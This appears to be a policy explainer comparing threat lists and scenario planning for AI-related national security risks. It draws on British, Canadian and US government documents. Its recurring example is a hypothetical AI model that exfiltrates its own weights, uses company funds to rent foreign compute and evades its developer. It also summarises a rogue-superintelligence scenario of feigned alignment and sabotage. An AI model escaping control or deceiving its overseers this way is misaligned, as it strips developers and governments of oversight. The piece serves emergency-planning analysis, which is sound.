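# Scenarios and Threat Lists: Two Ways to Anticipate New National Security Risks from AI

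## What are threat lists and scenarios, and what is each used for?

Governments have to prepare for emergencies, including kinds that have never happened anywhere. Officials can make a threat list, judge how likely and how damaging each threat is, and give the worst the most attention. They can also write a scenario, which describes in detail how one emergency might unfold, and work through what they would see, decide and need at each point. Both methods are decades old, and planners used them for nuclear war, floods and pandemics long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence.

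### The basic terms

A *threat list* is an inventory of named threats, often ranked by likelihood and impact. Its most developed form is the *risk register*, an official list in which each entry has a likelihood, an impact and usually a responsible department. A well-known example is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. It is written for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary groups. Departments assess the likelihood and impact of the risks they own, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The register's 2023 edition covered 89 risks under nine themes, from terrorism to plant disease.

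A *scenario* is a plausible, detailed account of how events could unfold, not a prediction that they will. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early Hudson Institute text on the method, defines scenarios as attempts to describe "in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to the situation under study. Two of the uses it lists bear directly on new dangers: writing a scenario makes analysts deal with details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and a scenario can serve as an artificial case history where real cases are scarce.

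Planners often write a *scenario set*, a group of scenarios chosen to differ on stated dimensions. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, describes a common method in which planners pick two extremes for each of two uncertain features of the world and combine them into a grid of four scenarios.

A *forecast* is an estimate of the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. According to Convergence Analysis, good forecasters look for a reference class of similar past cases and work out how often the event occurred in them (the base rate). Many questions about AI have no obvious reference class.

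Officials use a threat list to identify what could harm the country and how badly. They ask forecasters how likely an event is by a certain date. They use a scenario to work out what they would see and do if the event happened.

### One threat in three forms

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to computers rented from a cloud provider. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what a scenario is useful for. The model would have to move its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and find enough computing power to run them. The result would be a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and they cannot readily regain it.

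In a register the threat takes up one line. Here is such a line in the British style, with invented scores:

> An unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Likelihood: 1–5% within the assessment period. Impact: 4 out of 5. Lead: Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

A minister can use this entry to set budget priorities, but not to run a response. For example, she can compare it with the real entry for a future pandemic, to which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, and conclude that pandemics should get money first.

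A forecasting question on the same threat might read:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI developer or a national government publicly confirm that an AI model copied its own weights to computers outside its developer's control, without instruction from any person and before the developer had released it?

A forecaster answers with a probability, say 4%, and revises it as news comes in. Much of the work goes into wording the question, such as deciding whether it counts if a tester prompted the model to try, or if the model moved only half of its weights. The question includes the words "publicly confirm" so that someone can settle it on the day. But if a model copied itself and nobody noticed, the answer would be recorded as "no", so a forecaster can give this question a low probability and still think there is a fair chance that a model will copy itself undetected.

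And here is a short scenario:

> It is a Thursday night in March. An AI company is using an unreleased model to write and run code for its own research, and has given it a login to the company's cloud accounts. Over six hours the model moves its weights out in small pieces. It then uses a company payment card to rent a few dozen AI chips from a provider in another country, and by morning a copy is running there. The provider sees nothing unusual about its new customer, whose payments clear. At the company, an engineer notices unusually heavy outgoing traffic and assumes a colleague is moving a dataset. On Monday the colleague says he wasn't. The security team finds the rented account, but the password no longer works. One team member thinks the government ought to know and starts looking for a number to call.

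Mengesha and colleagues argue that imagining such a case is enough to work out who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need.

The provider and the engineer could each notice something wrong, but the provider has no reason to be suspicious of its billing records, and the engineer has an innocent explanation for the traffic logs. No official knows anything until someone phones four days in.

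Deciding which agency is responsible is harder. A cybersecurity agency might treat the event as a breach, although no outsider broke in. A government AI testing institute would understand the model best but might have no power to give orders. The police could investigate the event as a theft but find no thief. If no one has assigned responsibility beforehand, the agencies will have to work it out while the copy is running.

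Someone also needs the legal power to make the cloud provider cut off a paying customer, and this provider is abroad. Mengesha and colleagues mention access to compute providers and mandated shutdown as powers a government might need here. Ordering a data centre to cut off a customer is a *government capability*, a specific thing a government can do to a specific target. If the government can order this only on its own territory, it has to ask another government for help, and it would be good to know in advance which one.

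These answers are the same whether the likelihood in the register is 1% or 10%. This is the main reason to use scenarios when experts cannot agree on the odds, which planners call deep uncertainty. But the answers do depend on the details of the scenario. If the model had rented its chips at home, the legal problem would be quite different, and an official who had rehearsed only the foreign version might have prepared for the wrong problem.

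### Detection, escalation and response

In the self-copying story, things can go wrong for the government at several points. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government, divides the handling of an emergency into three stages. *Detection* means that officials receive information that a threat exists. *Escalation* means that they recognise the information as threatening and pass it to those who can act. *Response* means that those in authority intervene in time to stop or limit the harm.

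Under this definition, the government detects a threat only when officials learn of it. That happens when the phone call gets through, not when the engineer sees the odd traffic or the security team finds the rented account. The call is one *detection channel*, a route by which warning reaches government. Other channels are testing, company reports and intelligence.

A duty officer who takes the call may treat it as an IT fault at a private company and do no more than make a note. Wasil and colleagues describe two ways escalation can fail. A junior official may be worried but not know whom to tell, or may tell a senior official who dismisses the news because he lacks the background to see why it concerns national security. The second failure is most likely with capabilities that do not sound dangerous. Their example is an AI system that is very good at AI research, which sounds to most people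 like a commercial success.

Response depends on what officials prepared beforehand, how much time remains after the earlier stages, and whether anything can still be done. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government has few options once a model's weights have leaked or been published, because nobody can "unrelease" them. For this reason, in two of their three main scenarios they discuss prevention where a response plan would otherwise go.

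The stages are worth separating because their remedies differ. A hotline for worried employees improves detection, but it will do little good if no agency has the power to act on the calls. An exercise that begins with ministers assembled and fully briefed tests only the response, so it could go perfectly even in a country where the warning would never have reached them.

### Where the methods come from

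Herman Kahn is widely credited with originating scenario planning, according to *Scenario planning*, a page by SRI, a research institute that helped develop the technique. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, another research institute, which advised the US military during the Cold War. His ideas contributed heavily to American nuclear strategy, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. Nuclear war had almost no history to study, so he had to invent cases to analyze.

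The word "scenario" is older than Kahn's use of it. In his talk *Political-Military Scenarios*, RAND analyst DeWeerd (1967) recalled that in the summer of 1944 a general asked for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd knew the word only from radio and film scripts and thought the general was joking. In his account, the opening scenario for an early nuclear war game could be a sentence or two in which either the Soviet Union or the United States attacked by surprise. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, planners became interested in limited wars and had to explain what kept a war limited, so scenarios grew longer. DeWeerd also remembered a game with no scenario, in which the player for Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado. He wanted writers to explain every departure from the present and to leave out uninvented weapons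 and internal contradictions. He also knew that people wrote scenarios specifically to make a favoured weapon look good.

Business took up the method through the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack (1985), who ran the work there, describes it in *Scenarios*. Shell had been using a six-year forecasting system that in effect assumed current trends would continue. Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew of Kahn's approach and tried it on two local uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, which gave them four scenarios. These were useless for making decisions, as was the first set that planners showed to Shell's top management after the company took up the method in 1971. The scenarios showed managers only that the future was uncertain, which they already knew. The planners made more progress by studying what each oil-producing country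 would want. Iran's reserves, for instance, would start to fall within a decade, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output.

The article's introduction credits this work with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, "if not the timing". The historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on Shell's scenario archives, is more sceptical. It traces the practice to an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967, describes later accounts of Shell's foresight as mythologising, and argues that the company used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that big oil had a future. It also mentions a BP study that predicted that oil-producing states would restrict supply, so Shell was not alone in expecting trouble. But it finds that a scenario from the 1967 exercise did change how Shell thought about its relations with governments. This influence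 seems a better argument for the method than the oil crisis, and it fits the Harvard Business Review's (2013) conclusion that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future.

Risk registers grew out of civil emergency planning. Britain has published one since 2008. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, an earlier version of today's register, officials asked experts inside and outside government which accidents, natural events and attacks were reasonably likely to happen in the next five years and could do significant harm. This produced a list of about 80 types of event.

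### How the methods overlap

The two scores in the British pandemic entry are for a specific pandemic, one in which up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The Cabinet Office writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" of this kind for every risk in the register. Officials agree on the scenario before departments receive a spreadsheet in which to fill in its likelihood and impacts, according to an official description of the process published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

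The likelihood is also a forecast. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines it as the percentage chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period, so a single register entry can contain all three things. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a companion to the register, states that its scenarios are not predictions, yet the same exercise gives each one a likelihood. The two are compatible if one reads the likelihood as the chance of an event about that severe, and the scenario as one way such an event could happen.

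Scenario exercises also draw on threat lists. Wasil and colleagues begin each of their scenarios by naming a threat to national security. They took some inspiration from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose planners ask which realistic threats would be hardest for the nation to manage, what impacts those threats would have, and what capabilities the nation would then need. The first question produces a threat list, and the last is the sort of question people use scenarios to answer. A strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so, as Convergence Analysis observes, planners can use a set of scenarios to decide which questions to ask forecasters.

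In practice, the methods differ in what officials do with the story. For a register, they reduce it to a likelihood and an impact, because they need to compare it with dozens of others. In a scenario exercise, they keep the engineer, the foreign cloud provider and the missing phone number, because those are what they want to examine. The word "scenario" is little help in telling the two methods apart, and a government document with "scenario" in its title may contain either. *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another scholar's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

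## What did each method produce when one government applied both to AI?

Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that advises the prime minister and cabinet, has applied both methods to AI. In May 2023 its intelligence analysts wrote a two-page list of AI risks. In March 2025 it co-hosted a one-day scenario workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. AI advanced for nearly two years between the list and the workshop, so the choice of method cannot explain every difference in their results.

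### The 2023 inventory

The list, *AI Risk Inventory*, is an infographic made up of short blocks of text. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which was then the Privy Council Office's analytical arm, wrote it after consulting academics, companies, other parts of government and Canada's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Government of Canada (2024) later released it to a public inquiry into foreign interference.

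The first page covers systemic risks, which come from the technology and its spread even if nobody intends harm. The analysts noted that nobody could yet test AI systems reliably, that developers did not fully know how their own systems worked, and that a handful of firms owned the underlying models. They expected job losses, biased decisions and growing dependence on software whose weak points few people understood. They also expected governments to keep falling behind.

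The second page is about people who do mean harm. The analysts judged that threat actors, "such as states, extremists, or criminals", would almost certainly use AI for five purposes:

- creating and spreading disinformation and deepfakes
- boosting cyber attacks
- creating and proliferating weapons
- targeting and surveilling people
- enhancing military capability

Under each heading, they explained how AI might help and what could follow. On weapons, they thought AI tools could help someone gather information about dangerous substances and even obtain components, but might not overcome every barrier. On cyber attacks, they expected both attackers and defenders to benefit and did not claim to know which side would gain more.

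No entry has a numerical score, a date or a responsible department, so this is a threat list and not a risk register. The analysts didn't rank the entries either, so the list wouldn't help a minister with money for only one of the five problems choose between them.

In one sentence on the first page, the analysts called the future of AI highly uncertain and warned of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". The warning was sensible, but the two pages contain no procedure for acting on it: no signs to watch for, nobody assigned to watch for them, and no first step to take if a leap occurs.

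The analysts had a good reason to leave out recommendations. The secretariat's assessments are "policy-neutral" by design, according to a Privy Council Office guide to its products, so analysts describe a problem and leave the remedy to others. But policy neutrality doesn't explain why they left out warning signs, since choosing what to watch for is ordinary intelligence work.

Martin Green, who headed the secretariat, later told the inquiry's lawyers that the inventory was a first effort to look at AI as a threat and that recipients had shown significant interest in it, according to the Foreign Interference Commission's *Interview Summary*. His colleague Lisa Ducharme called the inventory a snapshot in time.

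### The 2025 workshop

About 30 people met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, among them security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by CIGI researchers Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the meeting. Participants received a background paper in advance and discussed its scenarios in groups. The published scenarios are adapted from that paper. The report gives its authors' views and does not commit the Privy Council Office.

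The authors built their scenarios from three variables. The first is the pace of capability gains, for which they sketched five trajectories up to 2030:

- *Stall:* AI in 2030 is barely more capable than today.
- *Plateau:* AI improves, then hits a bottleneck in some key abilities.
- *Fast:* AI keeps improving quickly and is heading for human level, but has not reached it by 2030.
- *Accelerating:* AI speeds up AI research, and by 2030 there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all cognitive abilities.
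- *Exponential:* Many AGI systems run in parallel and make still faster advances. By 2030 there is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human ability.

The second variable, controllability, is how reliably people can make AI systems do what they intend. It has only two values, high and low. The third variable is the number of developers at the frontier and the distance between them. There might be ten or more companies with similar systems, two close rivals (say, one in the United States and one in China), or a single developer too far ahead to catch. Distance matters because ten companies are hardly competing if one of them is years ahead.

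Five trajectories, two levels of control and three arrangements of developers make 30 combinations. The authors picked five:

- *Scenario 1, AI Stall.* Capabilities are only slightly better than in 2026, but AI is more reliable and almost everyone uses it. The main danger is misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states.
- *Scenario 2, Precarious Precipice.* AI does many tasks that take experts hours or days, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or about to take off. Countries that adopt AI too slowly fall behind, and those that adopt it too fast become dependent on it and may gradually lose human control over decisions.
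- *Scenario 3a, Hypercompetition.* Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence. The main danger is a catastrophic war between them.
- *Scenario 3b, Hyperpower.* One company or state controls the only superintelligence, and a small faction could use it to rule permanently.
- *Scenario 4, Rogue ASI.* Nobody can control the superintelligence, and it may disempower or destroy humanity.

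Three of the five scenarios therefore assume superintelligence by 2030. The authors deliberately chose extreme cases because these are the most challenging and planners tend to neglect them. They left out worlds with AGI but no superintelligence because they expected that stage to be very short. They also thought human control of a superintelligence was highly unlikely, but kept two scenarios that assume it because some companies and policy makers are aiming for it.

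These are reasonable grounds for choosing cases, but they left a gap. The authors dropped every combination in which AI is below human level and people cannot reliably control it, because control seemed more feasible for less capable systems. The previous section's example of a model that copies itself to rented cloud computers belongs in one of those combinations. Scenario 2 mentions possible loss of control of AI agents only in passing, which limits how well the set could have prepared officials for the AI agent incidents of 2026.

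Unlike the inventory, the report makes many recommendations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide them into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which address the worst outcomes of one scenario. Monitoring AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers are "no regrets" actions. A necessary bet for scenario 4 is the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

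A conventional planner would carry out the "no regrets" actions and keep the bets ready in case they are needed. The authors think there may be too little time for that, so governments may have to do both as soon as possible. But some of the bets conflict. For the stall, the authors would promote rapid adoption of AI by removing regulatory obstacles. For the precipice, they would set international limits on overall adoption if necessary. A government could perhaps pursue both, but it would have to decide which to prioritize, and the report gives no probabilities to help it decide.

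### Did anyone ask how the government would know?

The report's appendix summarises seven group discussions and a closing session. In that session, one participant said "we need as much warning as possible so we have enough time to respond", and another asked which objective measures and milestones to track. Others wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. Someone suggested designating some AI labs as critical infrastructure so that they could share information relevant to national security.

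The group that imagined China as the only holder of superintelligence came closest to addressing the detection question. It considered that China might keep the system secret, so other countries would have to infer its existence from Chinese dominance in education, health breakthroughs, technology and trade. Such dominance is an *indicator*, an observable sign that events are moving towards a given scenario. This indicator would appear very late, and the group recognised that other countries might realise what had happened only when they could no longer respond effectively.

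A group discussing an American superintelligence thought that a company nearing success might undermine its competitors before it announced anything. If so, a government that waits for company announcements will find out too late. Some in the group discussing a stall worried that institutional inertia would make security services miss important changes, which is closer to failing to escalate signs of change than failing to detect them.

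None of the published summaries describes how a warning would get from the person who first notices something to an official who can act on it. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so some may have gone further than the summary shows. But the format of the scenarios probably made the question less likely to come up. Each narrative opens with the words "The year is 2030", and in scenarios 3a, 3b and 4 the superintelligence already exists. Detection would have to happen earlier, in years the narratives mostly skip. The rogue ASI narrative does describe a sequence of events, in which the system pretends to share human aims, recruits human helpers and sabotages its rivals, but it doesn't say whether any official notices.

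The workshop could have included real Canadian institutions in its story. The Foreign Interference Commission's summary describes a committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants in their departments, that identifies intelligence that needs action, coordinates the response and decides what to brief to cabinet. One official said it could meet at very short notice. The Privy Council Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page mentions a crisis management cell that operates 24 hours a day. A facilitator could have asked whether a call from a worried AI engineer would reach that cell, and whether anyone on the committee would understand what the engineer was describing.

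### The two documents side by side

| | Government of Canada, AI Risk Inventory of 2023 | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, workshop of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One risk, or one harmful use of AI | A whole world in 2030, containing several risks |
| Role of a hostile actor | Organises the second page; mostly absent from the first | Changes by scenario: criminals and states, rival powers, a ruling faction, or the AI itself |
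| Treatment of time | The present and an undated future | A fixed year, 2030, reached at five different speeds |
| Treatment of surprise | One warning about sudden leaps in capability, with no procedure | Sudden leaps are part of the scenarios; calls for monitoring and emergency plans, with little detail |
| Recommendations | None | Many, most of them addressed to governments in general |

The entry on hostile actors shows a difference in what each document can represent. The inventory treats AI as either a flawed technology or a tool that someone uses. Its analysts worried that unpredictable autonomous weapons could cause accidents or unintended escalation, but they listed this under military capability, as a problem for whoever used the weapons. Cass-Beggs and da Mota tell officials that in scenario 4 "the AI is the enemy". That threat would not fit easily into a list organised by what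 states, extremists and criminals might do.

The workshop went further than the inventory in preparing for surprise, but it did not produce a usable plan. Scenario 2 describes a world in which capabilities could jump at any time, and the authors want governments to monitor AI research and be able to slow or pause it. For a rogue superintelligence, they suggest isolating or destroying the data centre where it runs, or even shutting down the internet. But they don't specify which measurement would justify these actions, who in Canada would order them, or under what law. They recommend mechanisms to detect a rogue system early but don't describe any. They also warn that such a system might evade detection, which is why they consider prevention far safer.

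The recommendations do not assign tasks to any named Canadian department. One participant proposed an "AI mission office", but the report does not describe the office's powers. The report is meant as a starting point for more detailed planning, so these omissions are consistent with its purpose. Still, a department that received it would have to work out for itself what to do next.

The scenarios also have no probabilities. The authors call the stall unlikely, but they don't estimate how likely a rogue superintelligence is compared with a war between two controlled ones. They use a figure of five percent once, as an illustration, arguing that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were that low, it would be irresponsible for governments to ignore it. This argument justifies some preparation, but it isn't enough to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

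Without probabilities, readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian security research network, wrote that, according to the exercise, governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The workshop report instead calls for preparation for a full range of futures, including the *possibility* of such systems. The Network's account leaves out the stall and precipice scenarios.

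### How much of the difference comes from the method?

The workshop's concern with uncontrollable AI is partly due to when it took place. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which AI models schemed or pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims. That research did not exist when the analysts wrote in May 2023. Researchers had been warning about uncontrollable superintelligence for years, so the analysts could still have included the danger, but they had less evidence to show a sceptical reader.

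The intelligence analysts also had to stay neutral on policy, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote for a CIGI programme whose stated purpose is to advance international governance of AI. They recommend international cooperation in all five scenarios. That advice may well be right, but writers with a different mission could have drawn other lessons from the same 30 combinations.

It is fairer to compare the methods using facts that both documents contain. All three of the workshop's variables have a counterpart on the first page of the inventory. The analysts had noted, in separate blocks of text, that capabilities might leap, that developers didn't fully understand their systems, and that a few firms controlled the models. They connected the concentration of ownership with the lack of reliable tests, but only to warn that society might come to rely on fragile technology.

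The workshop's scenario writers had to combine the same observations. If AI capabilities leap and one developer is far ahead, the danger depends on whether anyone can control the resulting system. It is tyranny if someone can and extinction if no one can. A government would prepare for tyranny by putting checks on whoever runs the system, and for extinction by stopping anyone from building it. The inventory had included the facts needed for this reasoning two years earlier, but the list format gave nobody a reason to combine them. This is the best evidence for scenarios in this comparison, although an analyst could also have combined the facts in an ordinary memo.

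However, the method does not determine the subject. Another part of the Canadian government, its foresight unit Policy Horizons Canada, published four AI scenarios in *Foresight on AI* in February 2026, less than a year after the Ottawa workshop. The scenarios are about everyday life, relationships, unreliable AI and work. They don't include superintelligence and hardly mention national security, although Policy Horizons staff had run two of the workshop's discussion groups.

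The scenarios contain invented objects from the future. A parent reads on a school dashboard that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his peers, and a park sign warns hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear. In a made-up news post, a faulty software update, rather than an attack, shuts down more than a million robots worldwide, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The inventory's analysts had warned in general terms about dependence on brittle technology, and the robot story gives emergency planners a specific case to work through. But Policy Horizons offers no specific policy guidance, and the story ends before any government responds.

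In addition to its list, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had by June 2024 run a red-team exercise on how AI could threaten or strengthen election security. In a red-team exercise, participants look for ways to attack or misuse something. Ducharme told the inquiry that participants considered what might happen in future as well as what officials had already seen. They included staff from Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, and the Leaders' Debates Commission. The subject was far narrower than anything discussed in Ottawa, and some participants would have had to deal with the problem themselves. Another official said the government was already using the results in its operations, for example to identify and take down deepfakes.

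## What do threat lists do well, and what do they miss?

Canada's inventory listed AI risks without scores, owners or dates. Fuller lists include all three, and most of a list's usefulness to a government comes from them.

### What lists are good for

An act of Congress requires US intelligence agencies to publish a list of threats every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers drug cartels, migration, terrorism, the Arctic, AI, quantum computing, satellites, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and five regions of the world in a little over 30 pages. No scenario exercise could cover so much, since the Ottawa workshop spent a whole day on just five scenarios about one technology.

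An entry can be exact when the threat is familiar. The analysts expect the number of missiles that could strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They report that officials seized more than 11,000 pounds of fentanyl at the Mexican border in 2025, while seizures at the Canadian border rose from 2 pounds to 77 over three years. A member of Congress can use the seizure figures to decide where to send inspectors. Customs officers can collect these figures because they already know fentanyl is dangerous and have a chemical test for it.

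Much government testing of AI works the same way. As Mengesha and colleagues note, AI safety institutes test models for dangerous capabilities before release. An evaluator worried about nerve agents can write questions about them, and will probably learn more than one looking for danger in general.

A list can also make someone responsible for each threat. In Britain, the department that deals with a subject day to day leads on identifying its serious risks and planning for them, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The energy department, for example, is responsible for planning for a national power cut. Since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, the Cabinet Office has jointly led on risks that would affect the whole system. The UK Government kept the departments in charge of planning because it feared that duplicating their work at the centre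 would leave people unsure whom to deal with.

Finally, officials can compare the entries in a threat list. The UK Government rates all 95 entries in the 2026 National Risk Register, 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, on the same two five-point scales. Under an earlier version of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials also coloured the grid formed by the scales to help decide which risks were likely to need their own plan (red) and which could share a general one. Any country with a limited budget has to make that choice, and it is hard to make from a set of narrative scenarios.

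### AI in the Annual Threat Assessment

AI takes up about a page of the American document. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI a defining technology of the century and writes mainly about competition. China aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, and both countries want to design and make advanced chips at home. The analysts also note that militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting.

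They give loss of control two sentences, one calling it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and the other calling for careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before these applications are widely deployed. They don't describe how people might lose control, how likely that is, or what the first sign would be. They qualify judgments with "probably" and "almost certainly" elsewhere in the document, but not in the AI section.

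The section on cyber attacks names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, ransomware groups and hacktivists (activists who break into computers), but it doesn't mention AI. Neither heading covers an AI system that attacks a company without anyone's instruction. Canada's analysts had the same difficulty in 2023, when they organised their threats around the people who might use AI.

Some of this is deliberate, since the assessment concentrates on the coming year and the agencies offer policy makers more detail in classified briefings. But the problem extends beyond new technology. The National Interest (2026) praised the document overall but complained that it hedges on ongoing cyber operations and on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis, a subject analysts have studied for decades.

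### How a risk gets into the British register

The earlier method guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes how a risk got into the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the public register is based. A department proposed the risk and supplied evidence. A cross-government steering group then asked whether its consequences differed from those of existing entries, whether it was much more likely than similar ones, and where it would fall on the grid.

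To qualify, a risk had to be a civil emergency as defined in law or a serious threat to national security. It also had to be credible within two years, do considerable harm and not duplicate another entry. If a risk passed, the department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for it and scored the harm from zero to five on many measures, from deaths to public outrage. Officials kept some rejected proposals "under review" to reconsider later.

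Mengesha and colleagues argue that such rules exclude the kind of risk that advanced AI poses. However, their summer 2026 paper cites a 2018 journal article and a 2021 parliamentary report for the time horizon and the minimum likelihood, and the government has revised its method since those sources were published.

| Claim by Mengesha and colleagues | Earlier method guide | Public guide to the 2026 register |
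|---|---|---|
| Emerging risks more than two years away are excluded | Correct | Out of date for non-malicious risks, which now have a five-year horizon; correct for malicious ones |
| Risks with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000 are excluded | Broadly correct, but an attack could also qualify on evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability | No minimum given; the lowest band is "<0.2%" |
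| AI is a chronic risk, not an acute one | Chronic risks such as modern slavery sat in the same assessment as acute ones | Correct, but departments must also show how AI affects acute risks |

Officials can now look five years ahead for non-malicious risks. This matters for AI because those risks presumably include a model copying itself to rented computers when nobody meant it to. For malicious threats, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital, officials look two years ahead, because these threats can change much more quickly.

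The minimum likelihood may still be in the classified guidance, but it was probably never the main obstacle. One in 100,000 is a very low threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues themselves point out that some forecasts put the risks of advanced AI well above it. In one place, the earlier guide wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small. The error may have gone unnoticed because few proposals came close to the threshold.

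Evidence was a more serious obstacle. Under the earlier rules, officials could reject a risk because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", or because the description was too specific to score. Suppose a department had proposed the self-copying model. A copy that was merely running on rented chips would have caused no deaths, evacuations or loss of water supply. According to the guide, a risk scoring zero in several categories was unlikely to qualify. To raise the score, the department would have had to explain what the copy does next, which experts disagree about. Any method that needs an impact score, including the current one, has the same difficulty.

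The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. AI enters the register of acute risks indirectly. For example, the UK Government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to carry out.

A parliamentary question in February 2026 asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no, but disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's own AI risk register includes such scenarios. When the new national register came out in July, its guide described new entries on digital failure, data infrastructure, interference in democracy and several other subjects, but none on loss of control.

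The British government has put loss of control on a list, but apparently not the one that matters most for emergency planning. According to the Cabinet Office, officials use worst-case planning assumptions to judge the country's readiness in a National Capabilities Assessment. A department could do well in the assessment and still be unprepared for a danger that those assumptions leave out.

### The fault-tree experiment

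People who read a list tend to underestimate what is missing from it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this in an experiment about a car that won't start. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

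On average, people who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. A second group saw the tree without those three branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the group should have given that category about 46.8%, but they gave it 14%. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and gave the category 22.7% when it should have had 61.1%. Both groups moved most of the missing share to the causes they could still see.

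Experienced mechanics also paid too little attention to the missing branches, so knowing about cars was not enough to correct the error. People also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches. A government that lists six entries for cyber attacks and none for loss of control may therefore lead its ministers to worry more about the first, and less about the second, than it intended.

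The experiment doesn't show that the experts who compile a register make the same mistake. Its participants divided up a fixed total, whereas each likelihood in a register is judged separately, so leaving out one risk doesn't raise the scores of the others. Departments also consult specialists, and outside panels challenge their work. The causes missing from the experiment were ordinary ones that most drivers have heard of, and noticing that they were missing is a different task from thinking of something unprecedented.

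The experiment's finding applies more directly to a minister who receives the finished register. She sees 95 risks, from heatwaves to nuclear miscalculation, and could easily conclude that they cover nearly everything. The register has no line for "all other emergencies", so she doesn't even get the reminder that the participants had.

### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had already given a pandemic the highest priority when COVID-19 arrived. They had also considered other new infectious diseases, but expected them to be far less deadly. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. He also recalled a senior official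 saying that governments across the world regarded the British assessment as a gold standard.

Planners had prepared a different response for each kind of disease. The 2011 national strategy for influenza assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so the government prepared to treat the sick, keep services running and cope with many deaths. For a new disease such as a coronavirus, officials expected a small outbreak that they could contain by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. COVID-19 was too big for the small-outbreak plans, but governments could still slow it by testing, isolating and keeping people apart. Britain had no plan for doing this across a whole population.

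Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure to anticipate that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. That was part of the problem, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* report (2024) found that planners had also relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. It criticised them for neglecting how risks combine, overlooking long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people, and failing to connect the risk assessment to an adequate plan.

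The method encouraged departments to rely on one scenario. In the earlier guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials advised departments to avoid "multiple scenarios with very similar consequences" and to write one generic scenario where possible. Departments were supposed to note key variations, but they scored only the main version. This saves work and does no harm when the variations all need the same response. However, grouping risks by their consequences can merge emergencies that need different plans. Severe influenza and coronavirus pandemics both make many people ill at once and fill hospitals, but what a government can do about them depends on how the disease spreads, how long it takes to cause symptoms and whether a vaccine or drug exists.

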